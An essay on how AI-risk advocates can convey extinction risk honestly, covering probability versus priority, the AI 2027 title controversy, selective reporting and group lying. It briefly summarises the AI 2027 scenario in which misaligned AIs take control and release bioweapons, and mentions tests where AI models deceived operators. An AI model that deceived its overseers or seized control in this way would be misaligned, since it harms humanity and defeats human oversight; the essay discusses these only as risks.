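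Emphasizing extinction may lead people to think it is certain, not just to overestimate its probability. One LessWrong commenter thought most people can treat a 10% chance of doom only as "it won't happen" or "it's bound to happen". If so, a campaign that talks people out of the first belief will push many of them into the second. He offered no data, but fuzzy-trace theory also predicts that people will remember a simple category and forget the number.

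### A priority claim with no probability

The best-known warning about extinction from AI does not address how likely extinction is. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a "global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

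This is a claim about priority. It also implies that extinction is possible, but someone who puts the probability at 0.1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 90%. The two comparisons support that reading, since governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear war without expecting either to wipe out humanity. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times the sentence was short so that experts who disagreed on specifics could unite behind it. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes him as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", a phrase that refers to how much people could lose rather than how likely they are to lose it.

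The Center for AI Safety was less careful in announcing the statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". "On scale with" compares the size of the two risks, which a reader could take to mean how bad they are, how likely they are, or both. The signatories had asked governments to treat both risks as priorities, but had not agreed to a comparison of their size.

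A professor of AI who knew many of the signatories made a different criticism in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. He called them solid scientists who meant well, but complained that they had given "no tangible scenario" for how extinction might happen, which left the public with a general sense of alarm and nothing to do about it. The center's website listed eight kinds of risk, including AI-assisted manipulation of the news and support for oppressive regimes. He replied that, apart from weapons, it was unclear how any of these could kill the whole species, and that the people making the claim had to explain it. Altman had been similarly vague two weeks earlier, when senators asked him twice for his worst-case scenario and he eventually said that the technology could "go quite wrong".

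Hendrycks partly answered the criticism by email. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, reports that Hendrycks described "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", including its use to create exceptionally deadly bioweapons. Such weapons could kill very many people, but a "societal-scale" risk need not be a risk of extinction, so these pathways do not fully support the word "extinction", which made the headlines.

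The professor seems right to ask for more detail, but the criticism doesn't show that the sentence was misleading. People can reasonably prioritize a danger before they know exactly how it would happen. Still, without a pathway or a probability, readers could judge the claim only by the reputations of its signatories.

### The argument from expected harm

An advocate who spends most of her time on an outcome she thinks unlikely usually justifies this by the outcome's expected harm. She multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by how bad it would be, then emphasises each in proportion to the result.

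Suppose she sees a 10% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of serious damage from which humanity recovers. She counts extinction as 100 units of harm and serious damage as 5.

Extinction: 0.10 × 100 = 10

Serious damage: 0.20 × 5 = 1

Extinction accounts for 10 of the 11 units of expected harm (91%), although serious damage is twice as likely. On this reasoning, she could devote nine of her ten interviews to extinction without exaggerating.

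The weak point is the figure of 100. The advocate can look for evidence about the probabilities, but how much worse extinction is than other disasters depends on her values. A listener who cares mainly about suffering, and thinks people who die quickly suffer little, might rate extinction at only 10. It would then contribute 0.10 × 10 = 1 unit, the same as serious damage, and its share would fall to 50%. He would divide the interviews equally, even though he agrees with her about every fact. Someone who counts all the future people who would never be born might rate extinction at 10,000 or more.

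This table shows how extinction's share of expected harm changes with the probability and the values, if serious damage stays at 20% and 5 units.

| Credence in extinction | Extinction counts as 10 | Extinction counts as 100 | Extinction counts as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

An advocate who puts the probability of extinction at 10% and counts it as 100 arrives at the same 91% as one who puts it at 0.1% and counts it as 10,000. They would emphasize extinction equally, although the first thinks it a hundred times as likely. A listener can't infer the probability from the emphasis, and if he assumes that the speaker shares his values, he will often get it wrong. The speaker can easily fix this by saying, "I talk about this so much because I think losing all of humanity would be far worse than even a disaster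 that killed millions."

Expected harm is also an incomplete guide to priority because it doesn't account for how much anyone can reduce each danger. Suppose one programme would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.99%, and another, at the same cost, would cut the chance of serious damage from 20% to 19%. Using the advocate's own values, the first prevents 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 units of expected harm and the second prevents 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The second does five times as much good, even though extinction makes up 91% of the expected harm. An advocate who says extinction "deserves priority" therefore owes her listeners some reason to think spending on it would meaningfully reduce the risk.

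### Credences of 40%, 10% and 0.1%

Advocates with credences of 40%, 10% and 0.1% all think extinction is less likely than not. Suppose each emphasises extinction so heavily that listeners end up believing the chance is 50%. As in the earlier test, each voter supports a costly halt to AI development if the chance of extinction exceeds their own threshold.

If she puts the chance of extinction at 40%, the misunderstanding changes the votes only of people whose threshold lies between 40% and 50%. There are probably few of them, since someone who would accept a 40% chance of extinction is unlikely to reject a 45% chance. Her emphasis therefore does little harm, though she should still not say "probably".

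At 10%, it changes the votes of people with thresholds between 10% and 50%, as in the earlier example, and there could be many such people. She should give her number whenever she has time.

The advocate at **0.1%** can still make the priority claim sincerely. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies amounts to eight million expected deaths:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

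But most voters who support a halt because they believe the chance is 50% might well withdraw their support if they learned that she thinks it is 0.1%. She may herself prefer a cheaper policy, such as more research. Given her estimate, it is seriously misleading for her to repeat "AI could kill us all" in every interview without a number, and she should give the number without waiting to be asked.

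So the lower an advocate's credence, the more she needs to state it, which is awkward because a lower number makes a weaker headline.

Doctors seem to manage this problem every day. Imagine a drug that causes a fatal allergic reaction in one patient in 50,000. A doctor might spend half the appointment on the reaction, describing the swelling in the throat so that the patient knows to call an ambulance at once if it starts. The patient doesn't conclude that the drug will probably kill him, because the doctor wouldn't have prescribed it if she expected that. In the European Union, the leaflet in the box will probably also call the reaction "very rare", which means fewer than one patient in 10,000.

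An AI advocate has none of these safeguards. When she asks for a halt, she is like a doctor withdrawing the drug, so listeners will infer that the danger is high. She has no leaflet giving the frequency of extinction, because nobody has observed one. If she also names no pathway, her listeners don't know what to watch for, as the professor of AI complained. The doctor would lose her safeguards too if she described only the fatal reaction and didn't say it was rare. A patient who then refused the drug might be in more danger from his untreated illness than from the drug.

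### Two climate warnings

Climate scientists and campaigners have already shown two ways in which a possible disaster can turn into an expected one.

The first involved the label "business as usual". Climate modellers used four standard pathways for the build-up of greenhouse gases this century. The highest was RCP8.5, named for the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre that it would bring by 2100. Many researchers and journalists gave it this label, which most people take to mean what will happen if governments do nothing new.

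Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in January 2020 that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. To reach it, the world would generally have to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century. Policies already in place pointed to warming of around 3°C, rather than the nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They wanted anyone who used the scenario to call it an unlikely worst case, but they didn't ask researchers to abandon it.

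Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied later that year that total emissions since 2005 had followed RCP8.5 more closely than any other pathway, and that it remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. That is a good reason to keep using it for the near term, but a much weaker reason to call it business as usual through 2100, because the years after 2050 depend on coal that people may never burn. Describing a study's assumptions as "business as usual" can mislead people even if the study is sound.

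The second mistake was a plain forecast. In 2019, leading figures in the protest group Extinction Rebellion claimed that climate change would kill billions of people, some of them within a few decades. That October, the BBC interviewer Andrew Neil asked one of its spokespeople, Zion Lights, for the scientific basis. She acknowledged that scientists disputed the figures, then talked about drought, wildfires and mass migration. Neil answered that those were serious problems but didn't add up to billions of deaths.

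Lights could have defended the claim that mass deaths were possible under extreme warming, or that preventing them deserved priority. But the group had made a stronger claim, and she had to retreat to a weaker one on camera. An advocate who says "AI will kill us" and then retreats to "it could" under questioning will look just as bad, even if the weaker claim is true and alarming enough.

### The case for studying the worst case

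Experts should still speak up about unlikely disasters, despite these examples. In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin (2019) argues that people reach the worst outcomes only if they are "incredibly stupid and incredibly unlucky", and that dismissing plausible worst cases makes both more likely. He cites the ozone hole as a real surprise, because scientists knew about the relevant chemistry in theory but hadn't thought it important enough to include in their predictions.

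Gavin wants researchers to rule out impossible disasters as firmly as they study plausible ones. He says, for example, that a sudden release of methane large enough to seriously affect the global climate won't happen, because there isn't enough methane and the Arctic has been warmer before without releasing it. Ruling out AI scenarios is much harder. There is no geological record of superintelligence, so researchers have less evidence to go on.

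He doubts that scientists habitually play down alarming results. A fellow climate scientist disagreed in the comments, writing that people who have always lived in a stable world find it hard to imagine a very different one, and that colleagues ridicule those who make bold claims. Reports that many authors must agree on also tend towards what the most cautious of them will accept.

Lawrence (2020), in *Why Isn't Everybody Panicking?*, goes further and suggests that scientists who keep quiet about worst cases may be breaching a moral duty to be "a little more scary". She notes that the IPCC's models left out tipping points, such as thawing permafrost, which releases more greenhouse gas and causes further warming. If scientists wait for incontrovertible proof of such an effect, they will get it only once the damage has begun and can no longer be prevented.

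Lawrence's argument about timing is strong, and it applies to AI at least as well, since no one could collect proof after extinction. It justifies telling people about the worst case, but not exaggerating how likely it is. Lawrence concedes that the future may be less bad than the one described in the magazine article she defends, David Wallace-Wells's *The Uninhabitable Earth*. A scientist can fulfill her duty by describing the worst case in full and making clear that it is the worst case.

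### The title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes month by month how superhuman AI might arrive. It gave readers the concrete pathway that critics of the 2023 statement had found missing. In the story, AI systems automate their own improvement during 2027 and far surpass human experts by the end of the year. Readers then choose between two endings. In the "race" ending, AIs that don't share human goals take control, build a robot economy, and in mid-2030 release biological weapons that kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, an AI company pauses long enough to make its systems safer, and humanity survives.

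A detailed answer to how AI could kill everyone may lead readers to overestimate the chance that it will. Tversky and Kahneman found in the early 1980s that people rated a flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more probable than a flood of the same size somewhere in North America from any cause. The first cannot be more probable, because it is one case of the second, but the detail made it easier to picture.

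The authors were unsure about the story's most frightening details. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland gives a less than 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill all humans. He thinks the AI would have to give up very little to keep people alive, perhaps by moving them to Antarctica. Many of his co-authors put the chance of extinction after a takeover close to 50% when they wrote the story. He also recalls thinking there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that an AI would have the particular goals they gave it. They added a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them seem more confident than they were.

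The title of *AI 2027* drew more criticism than its depiction of extinction. Many readers took the title as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027, or as the authors' median, the date by which they saw a 50% chance of it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the actual medians of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and of Lifland for AGI, which it defines roughly as AI that matches top human experts at almost all mental work.

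| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, on publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

So neither man's median was 2027 when the story came out. They described the year as roughly their mode, meaning the single most likely year. The mode can be earlier than the median if the later possibilities are spread thinly over a long period. For example, a forecaster might give these invented probabilities:

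- 2026: 5%
- 2027: 18%
- 2028: 15%
- 2029: 13%
- some later year, or never: 49%

The mode is 2027, because no other year gets as much as 18%. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. This forecaster could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is a 77% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of it. Kokotajlo's actual forecasts are also widely spread. According to a comment under Ord's *broad timelines*, one of them implies a 28% chance that transformative AI will arrive during the current US presidential term, a 35% chance during the next one, and a 24% chance after the term following that.

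### How the authors disclosed the difference

The first footnote on the front page of *AI 2027* disclosed the gap, explaining that the authors' medians were "somewhat longer" than the story's dates, which were "something like our mode". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a 20% chance that things move at least that quickly. Kokotajlo says he also mentioned his longer timelines in interviews.

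But that footnote was attached to a sentence that called the story "our best guess about what that might look like". Readers who saw only the title and that sentence would reasonably expect superhuman AI in 2027. The AI Futures Project concedes that the authors didn't report their old medians very prominently.

Under Ord's post, one commenter said that choosing the most likely year still felt "a bit disingenuous" when the medians were 2028 and 2031. He would have set the story between 2028 and 2030, because people who remember the title in 2028 may dismiss the whole story. A co-author replied that using the mode is fine if the writer is open about it and the year isn't in the extreme tails of the forecast. He said Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they started, and moving the whole story back a year would have taken a lot of work. Another commenter argued that it can be prudent to warn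 people about a danger much sooner than they expect it, even if it is less than 50% likely to arrive by then.

That last argument is right about warnings but doesn't quite settle whether a title can do the same. A government deciding whether to prepare for powerful AI would probably do the same things for a 20% chance by the end of 2027 as for a 50% chance, but a student deciding in 2025 whether to start a four-year degree might not. If she took 2027 as the expected date, she could skip the degree and later learn that the lead author himself had thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after that year.

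Kokotajlo has said that he and his coauthors surveyed possible titles, that discussions persuaded him the title should be short and include the year, and that in hindsight "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. A critic replied that this title would have been inaccurate in another way, because only a few paragraphs of the story describe what superintelligence looks like. Someone else doubted that any other title would have attracted as much attention. Adding a short subtitle such as "a fast scenario" would have warned readers about the dates while keeping the year and the attention.

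The misreading spread when the authors updated their forecasts. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. Some outlets also compared the old mode with new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since publication, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but anyone who took the 2027 in the title as his old median would have counted about three and a half.

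The team responded by publishing its past medians, adding a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*, and changing a forecasting website that journalists had misread. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimated that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. The year in the story's title hasn't arrived, so nobody knows whether it is wrong. Either way, the title didn't accurately convey what the team believed, and they could have made that clearer on the day they published it.

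### What an advocate who emphasises extinction owes her audience

These cases suggest some duties for advocates who emphasise a disaster they think less likely than not, but the duties don't limit how often advocates can talk about it.

Advocates should label a scenario where the audience will see it, such as in the title or first sentence, because journalists and casual readers skip footnotes. "Worst case", "fast but plausible" and "most likely" are short enough to fit there. The label should also make clear what kind of probability it refers to, because "most likely year" and "more likely than not by this year" sound almost the same.

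Advocates should **give their credence when someone asks**. They can say that it is a guess and explain what would have to happen first. One commenter told Ord that his friends found probability distributions baffling and that answers like "between 2030 and 2040" seemed vague. Ord suggested describing each date in plain words, by saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. The invented advocate could similarly say, "I think we'll probably survive, but I'd put the chance that AI kills everyone at about one in ten, and that's far too high." A listener would then know that she thinks extinction is possible, unlikely and urgent. If her credence were 0.1%, she should volunteer the number, because hardly anyone would guess it from her tone.

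Advocates should also correct a misreading once they know about it. They can't respond to every headline, and a newspaper may ignore a request for a correction. But when the same mistake keeps appearing, their own wording is probably part of the cause, so they should change the wording as well as publish a correction. If reporters keep hearing "AI could kill everyone" as a forecast, an advocate who puts the chance at one in ten can start saying so before they ask. Advocates have to do this even when the mistake is bringing in donations.

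## How true statements can add up to a false impression

An advocate can say how confident she is, label her worst case as a worst case, and still mislead people through her choice of evidence. Every finding she cites may be real and accurately described, but leaving out other findings can still create a false impression.

### Five findings out of ten

Suppose researchers have published ten findings about whether the risk from AI is high or low. If the risk is high, each finding has a 0.6 chance of being alarming and a 0.4 chance of being reassuring. If the risk is low, those chances are reversed. No finding depends on the others. Five turn out to be alarming and five reassuring. Before seeing any of the findings, an advocate and her listener both think there is a 10% chance that the risk is high.

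Bayes' rule says how far the findings should move them. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% credence means odds of one to nine:

0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9

Each finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting that finding if the risk is high divided by the chance of getting it if the risk is low:

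Alarming finding: 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5

Reassuring finding: 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

The advocate has read all ten findings, so she multiplies by 1.5 five times and by 2/3 five times. Since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, each alarming finding cancels a reassuring one, and she stays at 10%:

1/9 × 1.5⁵ × (2/3)⁵ = 1/9

She then tells her listener about the five alarming findings only. If he takes them for the whole record, he multiplies by 1.5⁵, which is about 7.6:

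1/9 × 7.6 = 0.84

To turn odds back into a probability, he divides them by one plus themselves:

0.84 / 1.84 = 0.46

He now thinks there is a 46% chance that the risk is high, while the advocate who persuaded him thinks the chance is 10%. If she meant him to believe that he had heard everything, she was paltering. Even if she didn't, her message fails the decision test for any voter who would support a halt at 46% but not at 10%.

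### What the listener knows about the speaker

A listener should weigh an advocate's findings differently if he knows how she chose them. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, which Yudkowsky (2007) posted on LessWrong, describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He must tell the truth but can leave things out. Boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones, so if he mentions that this box has a blue stamp, the buyer has some evidence that it contains a diamond. But the buyer should also take into account that the arguer chose to mention the stamp and would leave out any bad signs.

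Suppose the listener knows that there are ten findings and that the advocate reports every alarming one and no others. He can work out that the five she didn't mention were reassuring, so his estimate stays at 10%.

If he knows how she chooses but not how many findings there are, his answer depends on the size of the record he imagines.

| Findings in the full record | Reassuring findings left out | Listener's credence that the risk is high |
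|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 46% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% |
| 15 | 10 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.2% |

Suppose he thinks five and ten are equally likely. A record of five would have to be entirely alarming, which has a chance of 0.6⁵ = 0.078 if the risk is high and 0.4⁵ = 0.010 if it is low. A record of ten has a 0.201 chance of containing exactly five alarming findings in either case. He averages the two possibilities:

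If the risk is high: (0.078 + 0.201) / 2 = 0.139

If the risk is low: (0.010 + 0.201) / 2 = 0.105

The likelihood ratio is 0.139 / 0.105 = 1.32, which raises his credence from 10% to about 13%. If he thinks a record of fifteen is just as likely as the other two, he ends up at about 8%, so her five alarming findings have made him less worried than before. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes the same general point, that people who expect a campaigner to show her best evidence can reasonably count weak evidence against her. Yudkowsky adds in a comment that the listener's credence should rise with each point the arguer makes and drop when he stops, because the listener then learns that there are no more.

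A listener who also hears an opponent report all five reassuring findings multiplies the odds by (2/3)⁵ and returns to 10%, even without knowing how either speaker chose which findings to report. If the opponent has time for only two, the listener ends up at 27%.

### When silence gives the speaker away

Suspicious listeners can sometimes force a speaker to reveal everything. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Milgrom proved this for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman can hide any item or describe it vaguely, but he can't lie about it, perhaps because the buyer can check or the law forbids false advertising. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is bad. If the buyer always acts in his own interest given what he hears, the salesman will disclose everything that matters to the purchase.

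An invented example shows why. Every AI company has tested its model and received a safety score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and everyone knows this. If no company published its score, customers would assume each had the average score of 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would publish. Customers would then know that a silent company had scored at most 3, with an average of 2, so companies with a 3 would publish too. The average for silent companies would fall to 1.5, and companies with a 2 would also publish. Customers would then know that any company still silent had scored 1.

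The result needs two strong assumptions. Listeners must be able to check what the speaker reports, and they must know what she could have reported. Milgrom says that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves open what happens when nobody can verify how much data the salesman has. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a related case, in which the listener doesn't know how much the speaker knows, and finds that the chain of disclosures breaks down. Suppose half the companies in the example have never tested their models, and that these models are as safe on average as the others. A silent company may then have no score to report. Customers would rate a silent company at about 2.6, so a company that had scored 1 or 2 would do better to keep quiet.

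Voters listening to an AI advocate can usually look up a finding she cites, but they have no list of the other findings she could have cited. Laboratories could help by publicly registering each safety test before running it, so that people would notice when a result was missing.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of information. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A one-minute interview is similar if the viewer knows he is hearing the advocate's best points. The advocate doesn't deceive him, but he learns much less than she could have told him.

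### A propagandist who tells no lies

In 1954, the American tobacco industry's research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It emphasised studies that favoured the industry and questioned the rest. The industry also supported Wilhelm Hueper's sound research showing that asbestos causes lung cancer, because it drew attention away from cigarettes.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model with three kinds of agent to test whether such tactics could work without any false science. The scientists choose between two actions, such as an old treatment (A) and a new one (B). Everyone knows that A works half the time. B is slightly better, working 55% of the time in many of the simulations, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. They start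 with random credences. In each round, those who favour B try it several times, share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and update by Bayes' rule.

The policymakers run no experiments. They start out sceptical of B, listen to some of the scientists, and update in the same way. A propagandist who wants the policymakers to prefer A looks through all the scientists' results and shows them only those in which B happened to do badly.

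Every result he shares is real. Yet in many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Weatherall and colleagues found that several conditions made this worse:

- **Policymakers consult few scientists,** so the propagandist's selection makes up more of what they hear.
- **The difference between the actions is small,** so more studies point the wrong way by chance.
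- **Each study is small,** for the same reason. If B works 55% of the time, about a quarter of studies with ten trials will find that it failed more often than it worked, compared with fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 trials.
- **Many scientists work on the problem.** If a policymaker can listen to only a few of them, the extra scientists often just give the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

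A long scientific debate also helps the propagandist if he is already winning, because he can keep supplying misleading results until the scientists agree.

He could instead pay for his own experiments and publish only the ones he likes. To make this work, he should split his budget into the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 trials of B, he could call each one a study and publish only the 450 or so failures. But selecting from other people's work is often more effective, as well as cheaper and harder to detect.

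Journalists who try to be fair can have a similar but milder effect. In another simulation, a journalist reported one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had reported two results at random, and never faster. The earlier example shows why. If eight of the ten findings had been alarming, hearing all ten would have raised a listener's estimate from 10% to 56%. Hearing two from each side would have left it at 10%.

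The policymakers in the model are more trusting than Milgrom's buyer. They take each result at face value, and some count a result twice when they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When the researchers removed the double counting, the propagandist was less effective but the pattern was similar. The researchers accept that the model can't show how often real policymakers are misled this way, but given the history of tobacco, they think it probably helps explain the long delay in regulation.

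The propagandist in the model promotes the worse option, but the same method would work for an advocate who sincerely believes she is right. If many AI research teams run small tests and get different results, she has plenty to choose from. A campaigner could post only the tests in which an AI model deceived its operators, and a company's lobbyist could post only those in which it behaved well.

### Selective reporting without a propagandist

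People can also filter evidence without anyone organising them. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Davis imagines a society divided into Greens and Blues. A third of all facts seem to help the Greens, a third the Blues, and a third neither. In a Green city, anyone who mentions more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones is suspected of being a Blue and may lose friends or a promotion. Honest residents can stay out of trouble by keeping to the ratio, which doesn't require them to lie.

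Davis tries to measure the damage for a decision that depends on nine facts, three of each kind. His score for public discussion is based on entropy and is highest when all nine facts get equal attention.

| Who reports | What people hear | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People under no pressure | All nine facts equally often | 3.17 |
| Honest people who keep to the ratio | All nine, but each Blue fact a third as often | 3.03 |
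| Green partisans | Only the six Green and neutral facts | 2.58 |

Different residents mention different Blue facts, so none disappears completely. On this measure, their caution does little harm. But Davis warns readers to be suspicious of his made-up assumptions. One commenter also doubted the measure, because six facts left after someone has hidden three are worth less than six chosen honestly. The measure also ignores how people interpret what they hear. A newcomer who trusts the residents to report whatever they find will think the Greens are right roughly three times as often as the Blues.

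The same pressure could affect people who work on AI. Colleagues might question the loyalty of a campaigner who kept mentioning reassuring results, or of an AI company employee who kept mentioning alarming ones.

Davis proposes that people reveal how they select what they share. "Blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", he writes, because listeners who know about it can correct for it. One commenter tried this by announcing that he generally avoids national politics online, including gender and social justice, unless a topic is especially important to his work or to him. He noted that such lists go out of date and that announcing a new taboo can be risky. An advocate could say, "I've picked the results that worry me most." That is much better than nothing, but her listener, like the earlier one, would know the filter and not the total, so she should also say how many results there are.

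### Whether advocates may argue like lawyers

Courts accept one-sided arguments from lawyers because an opponent presents the other side, a judge or jury hears both, and everyone understands the lawyer's role. An advocate might point out that nobody calls lawyers dishonest for arguing one side, but that acceptance depends on these conditions.

Even then, the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Candor toward the tribunal* forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement to the court, though it doesn't require her to present the law impartially. She must also tell the court about any binding legal authority that directly contradicts her client's position if her opponent hasn't mentioned it.

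Lawyers face much stricter disclosure rules when there is no opponent. In an *ex parte* hearing, such as an application for an emergency order, only one side appears. The lawyer must tell the judge every material fact she knows that would help him make an informed decision, including facts that hurt her case. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge depends entirely on her for the facts. The comparison with lawyers therefore supports one-sided advocacy only when someone is there to answer it.

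Both sides of the AI debate have plenty of money, but a well-funded opponent doesn't necessarily answer the other side's arguments. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future, a political committee that favours lighter regulation, has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, which supports more oversight, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), Leading the Future planned advertisements about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant never mentioning AI. A voter could see dozens of these advertisements without learning about any reassuring findings about AI.

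The money also reaches some voters far more than others. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of campaign records, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York, lost his race.

Jurors have to hear both sides of a case, but nobody makes voters do the same in a public debate, and a voter can follow only the campaigners he agrees with. Elections settle many questions at once. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI committees lost that November, and that Public First called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. The result doesn't show that voters weighed the evidence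 about AI. A legislative hearing with witnesses from both sides comes closer to a trial, especially if the members ask good questions.

The third condition holds for some advocates. Most people understand that a spokesperson for PauseAI is arguing for a pause. But viewers are likely to assume that a scientist on television is summarising the evidence, so she should tell them if she is arguing a case.

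The strongest reason for arguing only one side is that the other side may do it first. Suppose the advocate reports all ten findings and a lobbyist then repeats the five reassuring ones. A listener who recognises the repetition keeps his estimate at 10%. If he counts those five twice, his estimate falls to 1.4%, so her fairness has left him too complacent. This is a real problem, but she can reduce it by pointing out that the lobbyist's five findings were already among her ten. If she leaves out the reassuring findings instead, anyone who hears only her will arrive at an estimate of 46%.

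Her duty to her listeners therefore depends on who else they will hear. In a debate with a well-prepared opponent, she can focus on the alarming findings and leave him to present the others. When she briefs a legislator alone, she is in the position of the lawyer at the *ex parte* hearing and should describe the reassuring findings too. In a short television interview, she can say that "five of the ten studies so far point to a high risk".

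## Whether a movement can mislead when each member is honest

A voter rarely hears only one advocate. In the same week he might hear Soares say that superintelligence would kill everyone, a policy adviser call for testing standards, and a researcher say that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. Even if all three say exactly what they believe, the voter will form a single impression of what "AI safety people" think, and it may be false.

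### How honest voices add up wrongly

Suppose a movement has 100 members who all state their true credence in extinction whenever anyone asks. Ten say 90%, sixty say 10% and thirty say 1%, so the average is about 15%:

0.10 × 90% + 0.60 × 10% + 0.30 × 1% = 15.3%

Television producers prefer alarming guests. They interview each of the ten most worried members nine times, each of the sixty once, and the other thirty never. That makes 90 interviews with people who say 90% and 60 with people who say 10%. The average that viewers hear is almost four times the true one:

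0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 10% = 58%

The viewers are in much the same position as the listener who heard only the alarming findings, except that no advocate decided what to leave out.

A donor could produce the same result on purpose by paying for press officers for only the ten most worried members. She would change what the public hears without asking any member to say anything different.

Members could also agree in private on who will say what. A dissenter on Lepoutre's scientific panel agreed to keep quiet, and campaigners could just as easily encourage a dissenter to speak out.

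### Whether a group can lie

In *Group assertion* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes two ways a group can assert something. Its members can act together, as when stranded tourists write "We need help" in the sand. More often, a group speaks through someone with the authority to represent it on a subject. Lackey uses this account to distinguish statements the group is responsible for from those an individual makes only for herself.

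Because spokespeople improvise, a group can assert things its members have never thought about. In one of Lackey's examples, Philip Morris tells its spokesperson that, no matter what, the company's view is that smoking is safe. A reporter asks about a disease nobody at the company has heard of, and the spokesperson says smoking doesn't cause it. Lackey thinks the company has now asserted this.

Jennifer Lackey argues that a group lies if it states something it believes is false and intends to be deceptive about it. According to a review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups*, this means a group can lie when none of its members does. People can authorise someone else to speak, and therefore to lie, on their behalf, but not to believe things for them.

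Suppose the staff of an AI campaign know that researchers are divided about extinction. They hire a press officer, give her only the most alarming surveys, and let her conclude that scientists agree. She says so on television and believes it. On Lackey's account the campaign has lied, even though the staff themselves have told the public nothing.

Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the division of group assertion into two kinds. Another objection is that Lackey's definition covers whatever a group means to convey, so it can't separate lying from misleading. If a company knows its e-cigarettes may explode and truthfully advertises that their smoke is safe, it has misled its customers, but Lackey's definition would make this a lie. One proposed repair is that a group asserts only what its spokesperson says explicitly, and only if the group takes responsibility for it.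 The group then owes reasons if someone challenges the claim, and deserves blame if it is false.

Megan Hyska raises a different worry in *On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023), arguing that Lackey's overall theory may let groups escape the charge of lying. The charge can be hard to prove when a campaign's members are divided. A campaign lies only if it believes its claim is false, and that is unclear when half the staff think a slogan is true and half think it is false.

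### Who speaks for AI safety

The wider AI safety movement can't appoint a spokesperson, as PauseAI and MIRI each can, because it has no membership list, vote or office. When Soares gives an interview, he speaks for himself and perhaps for MIRI, so a moderate in another organisation has nothing to retract if Soares gets something wrong.

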